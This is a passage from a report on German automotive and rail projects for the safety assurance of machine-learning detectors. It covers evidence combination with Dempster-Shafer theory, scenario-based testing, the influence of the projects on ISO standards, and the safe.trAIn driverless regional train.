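The same chance variation makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure works. Nagel points out that benchmarks usually report a single score per method, so an apparent improvement may be luck. The remedy is to train each network several times and compare averages, but this takes a lot of computing time. To reduce it, Valeo tried producing several variants from one trained network by repeatedly raising the learning rate sharply and training a little further. In the first trials, the variants differed less from one another than networks trained from scratch, so anyone relying on them would underestimate the role of chance.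 Later trials with other settings did not match the results of full retraining either, and Valeo thought that five runs per setting were probably too few.

Testing the measures one by one also took a lot of work, so by mid-2021 the partners had turned to common benchmarks. The original plan included a more demanding test, in which engineers would deliberately train defective networks and see which methods exposed the defect. They might train one network only on daytime images and another only on pedestrians in yellow clothes. Valeo's progress notes on this work package do not mention any such network, though another partner may have trained one.

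### Adding up the evidence

A safety case usually rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Valeo wanted to calculate how strongly they support a claim together. It chose Dempster-Shafer theory, in which part of the weight of each piece of evidence can be left unassigned. This distinguishes evenly split evidence from an absence of testing, whereas an ordinary probability of 50% can mean either.

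Valeo's procedure first converts experts' judgements of the individual sub-claims into numerical weights. A formula then combines these into weights for the top claim. Finally, the procedure translates the combined weights into a decision to accept or reject the claim, and a level of certainty in that decision.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the standard formula, Dempster's rule, works in the simplest case, where two tests bear on the same claim, that a detector is robust to noise. The first test gives a weight of 0.6 to "robust" and 0.1 to "not robust", and leaves 0.3 undecided. The second gives 0.7 and 0.1, and leaves 0.2 undecided. The rule multiplies each weight from one test by each weight from the other.

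| | Test 2: robust (0.7) | Test 2: not robust (0.1) | Test 2: undecided (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1: robust (0.6)** | 0.42 robust | 0.06 conflict | 0.12 robust |
| **Test 1: not robust (0.1)** | 0.07 conflict | 0.01 not robust | 0.02 not robust |
| **Test 1: undecided (0.3)** | 0.21 robust | 0.03 not robust | 0.06 undecided |

If one test is undecided, the product counts towards the other test's result, but if the two tests contradict each other, it counts as conflict, which totals 0.13. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by the remaining 0.87. This raises "robust" from 0.75 to about 0.86 and leaves "not robust" and "undecided" with about 0.07 each. The evidence therefore supports the claim to at least 0.86, or 0.93 if all the undecided weight favoured it. Both figures are higher than those for either test alone.

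That increase is justified only if the two tests are independent. If the second test merely repeated the first on the same images and received the same weights, it would add no information, but the rule would still raise the support for "robust" from 0.6 to 0.82. A third run would raise it to 0.92.

Tests based on the same synthetic data are a less extreme case of this. Each test leaves some weight undecided, partly because nobody knows whether the artificial images resemble real ones closely enough. The rule multiplies the undecided weights, 0.3 and 0.2, to get 0.06, as though the doubts were separate. But the doubt about the images is the same in both tests, and a second test on the same images does not reduce it. If this shared doubt accounts for 0.2 in each test, one can set it aside, combine the rest and then put it back. The support for "robust" is then about 0.77 instead of 0.86, and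 the undecided part is 0.20 instead of 0.07.

In the final months, Valeo applied its procedure to the brittleness workstream, assessing two networks under two types of disturbance, each at three strengths. The tests at different strengths probably used the same underlying images, in which case their results were far from independent. Nagel doesn't say whether Valeo corrected for this. The inputs were also expert judgements, so the final figure is less objective than it looks.

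### Claims that nobody had written down

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) raised a different objection in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. All three worked at Fraunhofer IKS, and the Bavarian economics ministry funded the study. The paper does not mention KI Absicherung but examines the same kind of argument, and Burton also co-authored the project's overview article (by Blank and colleagues).

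Cheng and colleagues begin with a common metric for detectors. A detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and testers divide the area this box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A higher value normally counts as better. But a high-scoring box can leave out a pedestrian's arm, and a car that treats everything outside the box as free space might hit that arm. A much larger box that encloses the whole person scores worse but is safer for such a car. They therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box completely contains the correct one.

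Their remedy is to measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover its pedestrian, take the largest values, and enlarge all boxes by that much while the car is driving. In their example, each box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. This doesn't help with pedestrians the detector misses completely, and the larger boxes may make the car brake for people standing safely on the pavement.

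The safety argument for this measure has two premises. The first is that, on the training images, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels, which are boxes marking the pedestrians' correct positions. The second is that the training images faithfully represent the conditions in which the car will drive. The conclusion is that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road. The team translated these statements into formal logic and used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to see whether the conclusion followed.

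The proof failed at first, even though the team had interpreted "faithfully represent" in an extremely strong sense, to mean that whatever holds for the network on all training images also holds everywhere in the ODD. The argument lacked two claims. One was the trivial mathematical claim that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The other was that the labels in the training data surround the pedestrians. With both claims added, the proof succeeded.

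The claim about labels is easy to overlook and often false. The wrong boxes in KI Absicherung's own artificial data are an example. The project had a safety-case pattern for dataset accuracy, where such a claim would naturally belong, but the partners worked out examples for only two of its four data patterns, representativeness and fidelity.

The missing claim also affects the calculation. If experts are completely certain of the two original claims, Dempster's rule gives complete certainty for a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues infer that the combined figure is at best an upper limit on the confidence the evidence justifies. Valeo's concept accounted for the assumptions the engineers had made, but it could not include one that nobody had noticed. The study left the other problem, correlated evidence, for later work.

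The theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the claims but not whether the claims are true, and no manufacturer could demonstrate the strong version of "faithfully represent". A careful reader might also have spotted the gap about labels without formal logic. The paper suggests that translating an argument in this way takes only mild effort, but its example had just four claims. KI Absicherung's overall argument combined graphs from several workstreams, many with claims in loose everyday language, so translating it would probably take much more effort.

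### What the project left open

The KI Absicherung plan included target values for the detector, with permissible ranges. The partners agreed on metrics, but there is no sign that they, a standards body or a regulator accepted a numerical limit that a pedestrian detector must meet. Comparing Valeo's results in this area with its aims, Nagel lists knowledge of how to structure safety arguments and many example GSN graphs.

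In one experiment, Valeo applied a standard correction for neural networks' tendency to be too confident in their predictions. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 1.9 to 1.1 on Valeo's scale. Valeo found no comparable values in the literature, and nobody could say whether 1.1 was good enough for a car.

The project also did not prove that results from synthetic images carry over to real roads. One work package was supposed to examine how far the test results could be extrapolated, and Valeo planned to check how well safety measures worked on photorealistic images, or on real ones if the project had any. Valeo tested the two monitors only on artificial scenes. It used real images in its repeated-training experiments, but to study the role of chance, so those experiments did not show whether synthetic results carry over. In its last progress note on this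 work package, from June 2022, Valeo recommended further experiments.

No one approved a production system on the basis of the safety argument. The project had no production system to submit, and its test plan was meant only as a starting point for releasing a product. Valeo had not yet run its planned product tests when the project ended. Nagel also treats approval as a future step, writing that future vehicles are unlikely to get an operating permit unless manufacturers can assure their AI functions.

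The partners connected the two halves of the method, the requirements from the safety analysis and the known weaknesses of neural networks, only in the last six months of the project. Valeo treated the weaknesses as causes within the loss scenarios, so that a network that meets a requirement also limits the corresponding weakness. This solution is reasonable, but the partners had little time left to try it out. In February 2025, slides from the rail project safe.trAIn still described matching safety requirements with evidence from machine learning as challenging.

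## How German road projects fed into ISO standards

When KI Absicherung ended in June 2022, its method was not binding on anyone outside the project, so it had to get into a standard to change what other companies do. Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to the committee drafting ISO/PAS 8800 and to ASAM, an association that publishes data formats for developing and testing vehicles. Two other efforts with German participation had already started taking their work to ISO, and more dates and documents are available for them.

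A project can influence a standard by giving the committee a draft text or by having its staff sit on the committee. The committee may also adopt the project's vocabulary or build on its published tools and file formats. Draft text is the clearest evidence of influence, because anyone can compare it with the standard. Shared vocabulary is the weakest, since both sides may have picked up the words elsewhere.

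### Testing by scenario

Developers cannot test a car in every situation it might meet, so they need a way to choose which situations to test. PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project with 17 partners, developed a basic method for cars that drive themselves on motorways between 2016 and 2019, according to slides by Galbas (2020) of Bosch. Two successor projects extended the method to city driving. SET Level, with 20 partners, built simulation tools between March 2019 and August 2022. VVM, coordinated by Bosch and BMW, developed the overall safety argument. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes both successors as "purely pre-competitive" projects with funding from the economics ministry.

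The method starts by describing every traffic scene in the same six layers. The first is the road, and the second is its fixed equipment, such as signs and barriers. The third covers temporary changes like roadworks, the fourth other road users, the fifth weather and light, and the sixth digital information, such as a radio warning of a traffic jam. This lets engineers change the weather, for example, without changing anything else.

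They then describe what happens in the scene at three levels of detail. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | On a dry motorway, a slower car moves into the automated car's lane |
| Logical scenario | Parameters, each with a range | Automated car 80–130 km/h; other car 60–120 km/h; gap 10–60 m |
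| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | 108 km/h; 72 km/h; 30 m |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. In this one, the automated car is closing in on the other car at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. Suppose its brakes take effect after one second and the other car keeps a steady speed. A 30-metre gap will have shrunk to 20 metres by then, so the automated car must brake moderately, at 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s². If the gap starts at 20 metres, it must brake hard, at 5 m/s². If the gap starts at 15 metres, it must brake at 10 m/s², which is roughly the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt and not achievable in the rain.

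One logical scenario can therefore contain easy tests, demanding ones and some that no car could pass by braking alone. Testers learn most from the demanding ones. They also need a rule for the last group, because a collision there is weak evidence of the system's quality. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 concrete scenarios, and ten for each of seven make 10 million. Because the number of tests grows so quickly, the PEGASUS projects ran most of them in simulation and used a small number of real drives to confirm the results.

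VVM went further and tried to show that a finite set of logical scenarios can represent everything that matters in a city. Galbas and colleagues support this with a method for describing the elements of the ODD, a formal proof that the resulting model is sufficiently complete, and a check during validation that finds no new kind of scenario. The value of the check depends on how long the testers look. If 1,000 randomly chosen encounters all fit the known scenarios, unknown kinds could still make up to about 0.3% of encounters, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of city taxis would encounter them quickly. The position paper's statement that the VVM approach can "convincingly prove" safety is therefore too strong, especially as the paper lists the role of AI in the safety case among the remaining challenges.

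### ISO 34502 and its Japanese origin

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), appears similar to the PEGASUS method. It sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating safety and applies to limited-access highways, the setting PEGASUS had studied.

But Japan proposed ISO 34502 and led the work on it. METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a release from the Japanese economy ministry, explains that an ISO working group started five projects on test scenarios in September 2018. The one that became ISO 34502 used the results of SAKURA, a METI project with Japanese carmakers and traffic safety institutes. METI has an interest in claiming the credit, but in earlier slides it shared that credit, writing that SAKURA had proposed the standard "in collaboration with each country" (METI, 2021).

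Under ISO 34502, the developer first sets a safety target, such as doing better than a competent driver, and decides which ranges of speed, distance and so on the tests must cover. Within those ranges, the developer looks for critical scenarios, which the standard defines as those with at least one factor that makes harm more likely or more severe. The developer then tests the system and compares the results with the target. If the system falls short, the developer revises it and starts again.

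METI considers the search for critical scenarios to be Japan's distinctive contribution. This search sorts possible causes of danger by whether they affect how the system perceives the road, makes decisions or controls the car. Three annexes of ISO 34502 follow this division closely, with one each on perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. Another annex covers "criticality analysis", which resembles VVM's way of finding its first test situations. This could be the German contribution, but ISO's introduction mentions neither PEGASUS nor VVM. VVM's interim results might have shaped the standard, but its finished method cannot have, because the position paper appeared in June 2024, 19 months after the standard, and deals with cities.

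Germany and Japan shared a vocabulary. Kitajima, of the Japan Automobile Research Institute, reports that SAKURA works with 58 functional scenarios for vehicles and 8 for pedestrians, from which it prepares logical and concrete scenarios. The German projects use the same three levels. Engineers in both countries could therefore exchange scenarios without much translation, but this doesn't show who borrowed from whom. VVM also took terms from ISO documents. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that PEGASUS was one of several influences on ISO 34502.

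ISO also warns in the introduction that following the standard may involve using a patent. The patent holder has promised to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so one party can still earn money from a shared method after it becomes a standard.

### From a white paper to a technical specification

The second route began in autumn 2018, when a group of companies started writing down what they could agree on about automated driving. They published the result on 2 July 2019 as "Safety First for Automated Driving". Audi's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework* names Audi, BMW, Daimler, Continental, Aptiv and the Chinese technology company Baidu among the 11 participants, and calls the framework non-binding. The 157-page white paper had 60 authors and covered Level 3 automation, in which the car drives but a person must take over when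 asked, and Level 4, in which the car needs no driver within its ODD.

According to the slides *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), the group applied to ISO on 4 September 2019, two months after the white paper came out, to have it turned into a technical report. ISO published the report as ISO/TR 4804 in December 2020.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) keeps much of the white paper's structure.

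| White paper, July 2019 | ISO/TR 4804, December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Twelve principles | Annex C: principles of safety and cybersecurity |
| Safety by design: capabilities, elements, generic architecture | Clause 5: capabilities, elements, generic logical architecture |
| Verification and validation | Clause 6: verification and validation |
| Appendix A: development examples | Annex A: development examples |
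| Appendix B: deep neural networks | Annex B: using deep neural networks in safety-related elements |

Together with the application to ISO, this is good evidence that the text itself passed from the companies to the committee. No comparable evidence exists for PEGASUS or KI Absicherung.

The white paper's advice on neural networks was fairly general. Developers should treat a trained network as a software component and take it through four stages: define, specify, develop and evaluate, and then deploy and monitor. Each stage should produce evidence for the safety case. KI Absicherung, which started the day before the white paper came out, spent three years studying what such evidence might look like for a single function.

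The companies also had to say how safe automated driving needed to be. They adopted a June 2017 recommendation by Germany's ethics commission that it should have a "positive risk balance" compared with average human drivers, meaning that it should cause less harm overall. According to the slides, this comparison is difficult because average human performance differs between Europe, the United States and China, and between motorways and city streets. A car with the same accident rate could pass in one country and fail in another. Nevertheless, ISO/TR 4804 includes a clause on positive risk balance, and ISO 34502 includes an annex on it.

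Competition law helped keep the content general. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Lanyi and Syguda, 2019), a presentation for Continental, opened with an antitrust note. It described the material as the partners' shared minimum basis, and said that a complete safety case for a real product depends heavily on its ODD and always needs further measures. Rivals can agree on a minimum without revealing how far their own products exceed it. But a minimum that 11 companies could accept in 2019 was unlikely to be demanding for any of them.

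ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, replaced the technical report, which could only inform, in April 2025. The new document is a technical specification, the type that KAN recommends for urgent safety matters. The committee gave it a new scope, wrote objectives and requirements into the main clauses, and revised the annex on AI. The developer must now define criteria for acceptable risk, and a quantitative risk balance is one of several "example solutions" for doing so.

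Almost six years passed between the white paper and the first version that contained requirements. ISO withdrew the old report in May 2025 and by December had marked the new specification for revision. The companies' original wording may have largely disappeared after so much rewriting, but the white paper was still the starting point that every later committee member had to work from or argue against.

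### Did KI Absicherung shape ISO/PAS 8800?

ISO/PAS 8800 is the first ISO document devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers any safety-related AI system in series-production vehicles except mopeds, from a pedestrian detector to an engine controller. DIN's *Road vehicles* project page dates the start of work to 10 September 2021, almost ten months before KI Absicherung ended. ISO published the document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), that December, two and a half years after the project's closing event. The timing would have allowed KI Absicherung's results to feed into the document, but the project's partners said only that they intended this.

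The best evidence that KI Absicherung fed into ISO/PAS 8800 is that Simon Burton worked on both. He headed the international group that wrote ISO/PAS 8800 and co-authored the project's overview article. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton*, he was director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch before he moved to the institute in September 2020. Both employers were partners in KI Absicherung. He also wrote a book chapter with Fabian Hüger of Volkswagen and colleagues from Continental, Bosch and Fraunhofer IAIS, which were all project partners too. In the chapter, Burton, Hellert and colleagues discuss how to derive acceptance criteria for a machine-learning function and how to organise the evidence that it meets them, and ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on both topics.

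So Burton, the head of the ISO group, knew KI Absicherung's work firsthand, but he didn't depend on it for his ideas. He had published on safety arguments for machine learning in 2017, two years before the project began, and has been a visiting professor since 2019 at the University of York, where AMLAS comes from. When one person works on a research project and a standard at the same time, it is very hard to tell which influenced the other.

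The standard was the work of an ISO subcommittee with a Japanese secretariat, and Burton had the leading role but was one of many experts. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization* overstates the institute's role when it states that the working group developed the standard under the institute's auspices.

There is also an institutional link. DIN's contact for the project has an office at Behrenstraße 35 in Berlin, the same address as the VDA, the association that started KI Absicherung. The shared address would have made it easy to exchange information, but it doesn't show that anyone passed on a particular document.

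In the introduction to the August 2024 draft of the standard, ISO states that the document harmonises concepts from an annex of ISO 21448 and from Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, and adapts a general framework from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety. The introduction does not mention KI Absicherung, but that is weak evidence that the project had no influence. The introduction to ISO 34502 does not mention SAKURA either, although METI clearly documents that project's role.

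The reference to ISO/TS 5083 matters, though, because Annex B of that specification descends from Annex B of ISO/TR 4804, which goes back to the white paper's Appendix B on neural networks. The white paper is therefore the best-documented link between German industry and ISO/PAS 8800. The draft complicates this link by also describing Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800. The two groups evidently drafted in parallel and took account of each other's text.

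Many of KI Absicherung's ideas have counterparts in the standard, but each counterpart could have come from another source.

| Subject | KI Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800, draft of August 2024 | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety argument | GSN graphs built from reusable patterns | Annex B: argument pattern for supervised learning | AMLAS |
| Finding causes of failure | STPA | Annex E: worked STPA example | STPA was already an established technique |
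| Words for weaknesses | "Safety concerns", "DNN insufficiencies" | "Functional insufficiencies", "output insufficiencies" | ISO 21448 |
| Countermeasures | About 80, including training on altered images and monitors for unfamiliar ones | Annex G: robust learning, data augmentation, out-of-distribution data | General research on machine learning |
| Data | Patterns for representativeness, accuracy and fidelity | Clause 11: dataset requirements, safety analysis and validation | AMLAS |

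The row on wording is the most informative. "Safety concern" was KI Absicherung's own label, and one might expect a committee that had adopted the project's framework to keep it. The draft's summary and list of contents use "insufficiencies" instead. Sämann and colleagues, who worked at Valeo and Volkswagen, wrote about "DNN insufficiencies" in 2020, but ISO 21448 already used the word for a system that works as designed and is still unsafe. The project's summary of its own approach is also too general to trace in the draft. Mock, Scholz and colleagues describe a method that starts from the risks and builds the safety case from arguments backed by evidence, and most safety engineers would describe their own work in similar terms.

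The draft standard does address one problem from the project's field with "assurance claim points", which mark places in an argument that need a separate justification. It gives examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. Using these markers might have exposed the unstated claim about labels that Cheng, Schuster and Burton found with their theorem prover, in a study separate from KI Absicherung.

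ISO/PAS 8800 also does not specify a number for how good a detector must be, a question the project left open. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles for building an argument specific to each product. The published version includes a clause on how to design metrics and thresholds, so the manufacturer has to choose the threshold and defend it.

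It is documented that KI Absicherung's partners meant to contribute and that the head of the ISO group had worked with them. Their experience probably influenced the discussions. Nobody has shown that the project led to any particular clause of ISO/PAS 8800, and most of the document could probably have been written without it.

The evidence on ASAM is thinner. ASAM's formats include OpenLABEL, for marking objects in sensor data, and OpenODD, for describing operating conditions. Marking objects had given KI Absicherung a lot of trouble. The announcement of Bossert's November 2026 talk, *Data loop for AI development in safety-critical applications according to ISO/PAS 8800*, presents the two formats as aids to developing AI under the new standard. An engineer who uses a format also adopts its categories, often without reading the research behind them, and this is how public tools spread a method.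 But the announcement does not connect either format with KI Absicherung.

### Safe AI Engineering

The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* puts the project's budget at 34.5 million euros, of which 17.2 million is public money. The VDA's initiative started this project too, and many of the 24 partners also took part in the earlier one, including Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Opel and Intel. Mercedes-Benz has joined. BMW is not on the partner list published by Fraunhofer IKS, although that list has only 23 names.

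Two newcomers matter more for the project's chances with regulators: the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, a government body, and TÜV AI.Lab, which comes from technical inspection. KI Absicherung had no partner of either kind. Working with these two organizations lets manufacturers find out early which evidence an assessor would reject, but it may make the organizations less independent as later assessors.

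The new project takes over the pedestrian detector and the idea of splitting the safety argument into contracts. It will test its methods in three steps, from static scenes to complex moving traffic. ISO/PAS 8800 is now one of its inputs, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Research and standards thus influence each other, and the partners will find out whether ISO/PAS 8800 is usable in practice.

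Its work plan also shows what the partners regard as unsolved. Fraunhofer IKS is to derive technical requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards, which implies that the standards do not contain them. It also wants to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument and how fully each contract has been met. Valeo attempted a version of this in KI Absicherung. DLR is working on databases that remain usable when the original system changes. That would help with the problem that caused Valeo's experiment on moving a sensor from the roof to the bumper to fail. The plan also lists the mixture of real and synthetic data, changing conditions on the road, and AI functions that keep changing after approval.

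The partners held their midterm event at a trade fair in Hanover on 16 September 2026. IAA Transportation's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* advertised talks, an exhibition of recent findings, and a demonstration area, under the question "Are we Ready for Safe AI in Real-World Use?" The announcement contains no measurements, so it gives no basis for judging how well the detector performed or whether the argument for it had improved since 2022.

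### New documents in 2026, and the approval rules

The working group behind ISO/PAS 8800 has begun work on measurement. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* records that a project of the same name, ISO/AWI TR 25026, began on 2 June 2026. "AWI" means that the committee has approved the work but has no finished draft. A second project, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* as ISO/AWI TR 25016, began the same day.

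Together, the two reports could supply an agreed set of measurements and some worked examples, which are what manufacturers miss most in ISO/PAS 8800. Because both will be technical reports, they can describe a metric or a typical value but cannot require anyone to reach it. The schedule would allow the reports to use results from Safe AI Engineering, and DIN's contact for both is again at the VDA's address. As with KI Absicherung, this makes it easy to transfer results but does not show that anyone is doing so.

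In March 2026, the VDA also published *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management*, a non-binding recommendation about AI as a tool in factories and offices. Its examples include cameras that inspect parts, predictive maintenance and a chatbot for quality staff. Its chapter on approving AI systems covers a company's internal decision to use such a tool. The volume explicitly excludes vehicle functions with an AI component, so it contributes nothing to the safety case for a pedestrian detector. It does show that the German car industry can agree on a detailed procedure for AI, with risk classes and assessment questions, where less is at stake.

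No known vehicle approval rule makes any of these documents compulsory. ISO (2023) submitted ISO 34502 to the UN's working party on automated vehicles, where experts from Japan and China presented the work on test scenarios that May. The working party received the information, which does not amount to adopting the standard. SafeTRANS, a German transport safety association, says the UN's new global regulation on automated driving sets requirements for the driving system and for the manufacturer's processes. Since those rules leave the method largely open, a manufacturer may well organise its safety case around ISO/TS 5083 or ISO/PAS 8800, and an assessor who knows them will probably find the case easier to check. The manufacturer would still have to convince the assessor that the car is safe.

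A separate UN group is at an early stage of its work on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* shows that by June 2026 the group had collected literature, definitions and use cases but had not finished its reference document. At the next meeting, the chairs proposed reworking the draft because of problems with its structure. The group now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, eight months before Safe AI Engineering is due to end.

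## safe.trAIn: a rail project with standards bodies as partners

KI Absicherung handed its results to standards committees, where they are hard to trace. The rail project safe.trAIn began in January 2022, six months before KI Absicherung ended, and ran until March 2025. It tried a more direct route by including two standards organisations as members, DIN and VDE. VDE is the German electrical engineering association and works with DIN through a joint commission called DKE. Both organisations received their own grants, and DIN ran the work package that was to turn results into published documents.

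### A train with no driver and no rulebook

The project used a regional train with no staff on board as its example. Driverless metros have run for more than a decade, but only on closed lines. A regional train crosses open country, where people, fallen trees or landslides may be in the way. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the train maker Siemens Mobility, that nobody yet sells a system that can run a train unattended in such surroundings. They add that German operators will be short of several thousand drivers in the coming years, so Siemens had a commercial reason to lead the work.

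The partners first looked for rules they could apply and found more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. They had too little experience with most of these to say how to use them at a given safety integrity level (SIL), the rating that sets how reliable a safety function must be. EN 50716, a railway software standard from 2023, recommends against using AI. *safe.trAIn*, the final report of another partner, Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg, explains that the older standards fit machine learning badly because it is probabilistic and its behaviour comes from data. The partners nevertheless kept EN 50129, the established standard for railway safety cases, as their framework and added the missing AI parts themselves.

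The project had a budget of 23 million euros, according to Railway International's *Digitalization and automation for driverless regional trains*, and the German economics ministry and the EU subsidised it. There were 17 partners:

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Industry | Siemens AG (coordinator), Siemens Mobility (technical lead) |
| Software and data firms | BIT Technology Solutions, Bridgefield, Edge Case Research, ITQ, Merantix, SETLabs |
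| Research | Fraunhofer IAIS, Fraunhofer IKS, Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences, University of Magdeburg |
| Assessors | TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD |
| Standards bodies | DIN, VDE |

Siemens was the only train maker in the project, and no train operator took part. The only obvious rivals in the group were the three TÜV companies, which compete for assessment work. This makes safe.trAIn a weaker test of cooperation between competitors than KI Absicherung, where several suppliers sold similar sensors. Siemens still protected its position by filing 25 patents during the project and blurring the detailed architecture diagram in its final report for confidentiality.

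### As good as a driver

safe.trAIn set a number for how good a detector must be, which KI Absicherung never did. European railway rules allow a company to justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one, and the partners chose the human driver for the comparison. They rated the driver's probability of error at 1%, a figure from a 1993 study at RWTH Aachen. Since a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, they expressed the target as a probability of failure on demand, meaning the system may miss at most 1% of obstacles. A separate risk analysis gave the same figure, which the project equated with SIL 2, the second-lowest of four safety integrity levels.

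In machine learning terms, the system needs a recall of 99%, meaning that it detects 99% of real obstacles. But the target applies to whole encounters, while testers usually calculate recall from single images. A system that misses a person in one image may detect them in the next, so poor recall on images does not rule out a good result per encounter. Good recall on images does not guarantee a good result per encounter either, because a hundred images of the same person are far from a hundred independent tests. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss.

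### Two ways of seeing the same obstacle

No single detector was likely to reach 99%, so the architecture combines several. Cameras and lidar feed separate detectors, some using AI and others conventional algorithms. Another component finds the track so the system can determine whether an object is in the train's path. A fusion stage merges the detections, and monitors check the components and the combined output while the train is running.

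The fusion stage can require several sensors to agree before it accepts an object, or it can accept an object that only one of them detects. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of two independent detectors misses 10% of people and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes.

| Rule | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 2% |
| Brake if either detects something | 1% | About 4% |
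| Brake only if both do | 19% | 0.04% |

Braking on either signal reaches the target but doubles the number of needless stops. Meller and colleagues say that mixing the two rules balances safety and availability.

The 1% depends on the detectors failing independently. If both overlook the same 5% of people, perhaps those in dark clothes at dusk, the combined system can't miss fewer than 5%. The project therefore insisted on "dissimilar" paths. Lidar doesn't need daylight, and a conventional algorithm isn't affected by gaps in the training data. The idea is sound, but whoever writes the safety case still has to measure how often the paths fail together. The fusion stage combines the detectors' degrees of certainty about whether an object exists using Dempster-Shafer theory, which Valeo had used to combine evidence in KI Absicherung. Correlated errors would also make its output look too certain.

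### The virtual test field

Test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange, so the partners built a virtual test field. The software loads recorded or artificial sensor data, runs the perception system on the data, calculates the metrics and passes the results to a tool that updates the safety case. If developers change a model, they can rerun the whole process. The partners tried the automatic reports on two components, the track detector and one of the fusion stages.

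Real data came from a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where Siemens Mobility drove a test vehicle towards dummies of people and cars. BIT, which had also supplied KI Absicherung, produced the artificial data. Data again arrived late. Geerkens and Sieberichs complain in *safe.trAIn*, the Düsseldorf university's final report, that labelled recordings were scarce and delayed, and late test data was one reason for extending the project by three months.

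The partners implemented 20 metrics and methods, covering performance, robustness, explainability and data quality. Most of these run offline, on test data with known correct answers. Those answers aren't available on a moving train, so online methods check the input or output for signs of trouble. One online method, PROWL from Fraunhofer IKS, looks for unexpected objects. Engineers supply five to ten example images of each kind of object they expect, and a general-purpose vision model turns these into a numerical profile for each kind. PROWL then compares every part of a new image with the profiles and labels as unknown any part that doesn't match one closely enough.

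At the Spandau site, PROWL flagged a shopping trolley on the track, as intended. It also flagged a small signal box between the two tracks, because signal boxes were not on the list. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues count this as correct in *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report, and it is by the method's own definition. But stopping for every unlisted signal box would make a train impractical to run. They also concede that the dummies often did not match the real objects in the example images, so the trial provides little evidence of how PROWL would respond to a living person.

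### A detector that found one person in six

In the most informative published test, Fraunhofer ran a development version of the person detector on images from RailSem19, a public collection of railway and tram scenes. The detector found 849 of the 4,995 people in the images, or 17%. It also reported 69 people who weren't there, so about 92% of its detections were right.

This is far below the 99% target, but the comparison is unfair because the count included people far from the track and crowds in city streets. Many of these people were tiny in the image. The analysts assumed that people less than 30 pixels high could be ignored, while those 36 pixels high should not be missed. They do not give the recall for the larger figures alone, which a safety engineer would want. Small figures may matter too, because a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 480 metres to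 stop and may have to detect people while they still appear small.

Some misses are harder to excuse, such as when the detector found one person in an image and overlooked another standing beside them. Weiß and colleagues suggest that the train's ODD might exclude inner cities. That is legitimate if the train never goes there, but most regional trains have to reach a station in a town.

The test formed part of a metric called visual inspection coverage, which divides the hours experts have spent searching for weaknesses by the hours the search should take. If they find an unacceptable weakness, the score drops to zero, as it did here. Fraunhofer deserves credit for publishing this result. However, the metric creates an odd incentive, because a less skilful inspector who finds nothing will produce a better score.

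The team could not repeat the test on the project's own recordings, because the labels were not ready and the recordings showed only two different people. Siemens Mobility mentions later validation reports with precision and recall for the whole system, but does not give the scores. No published evidence therefore shows that the system came near its target.

### The safety case and its assessors

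*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a keynote by a Siemens engineer, presents the safety case as resting on five pillars: a suitable development process, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. Strength in one is supposed to offset weakness in another. The case for the whole system follows EN 50129. For individual AI components, the partners drew GSN diagrams around a list of 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels, and looked for evidence that each was under control.

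But the partners had not translated the 1% target at the top of these diagrams into thresholds for the individual metrics at the bottom. Weiß and colleagues explain that the partners could therefore judge only qualitatively what each metric contributed. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough. In the slides, Zeller asks of the machine-learning results, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

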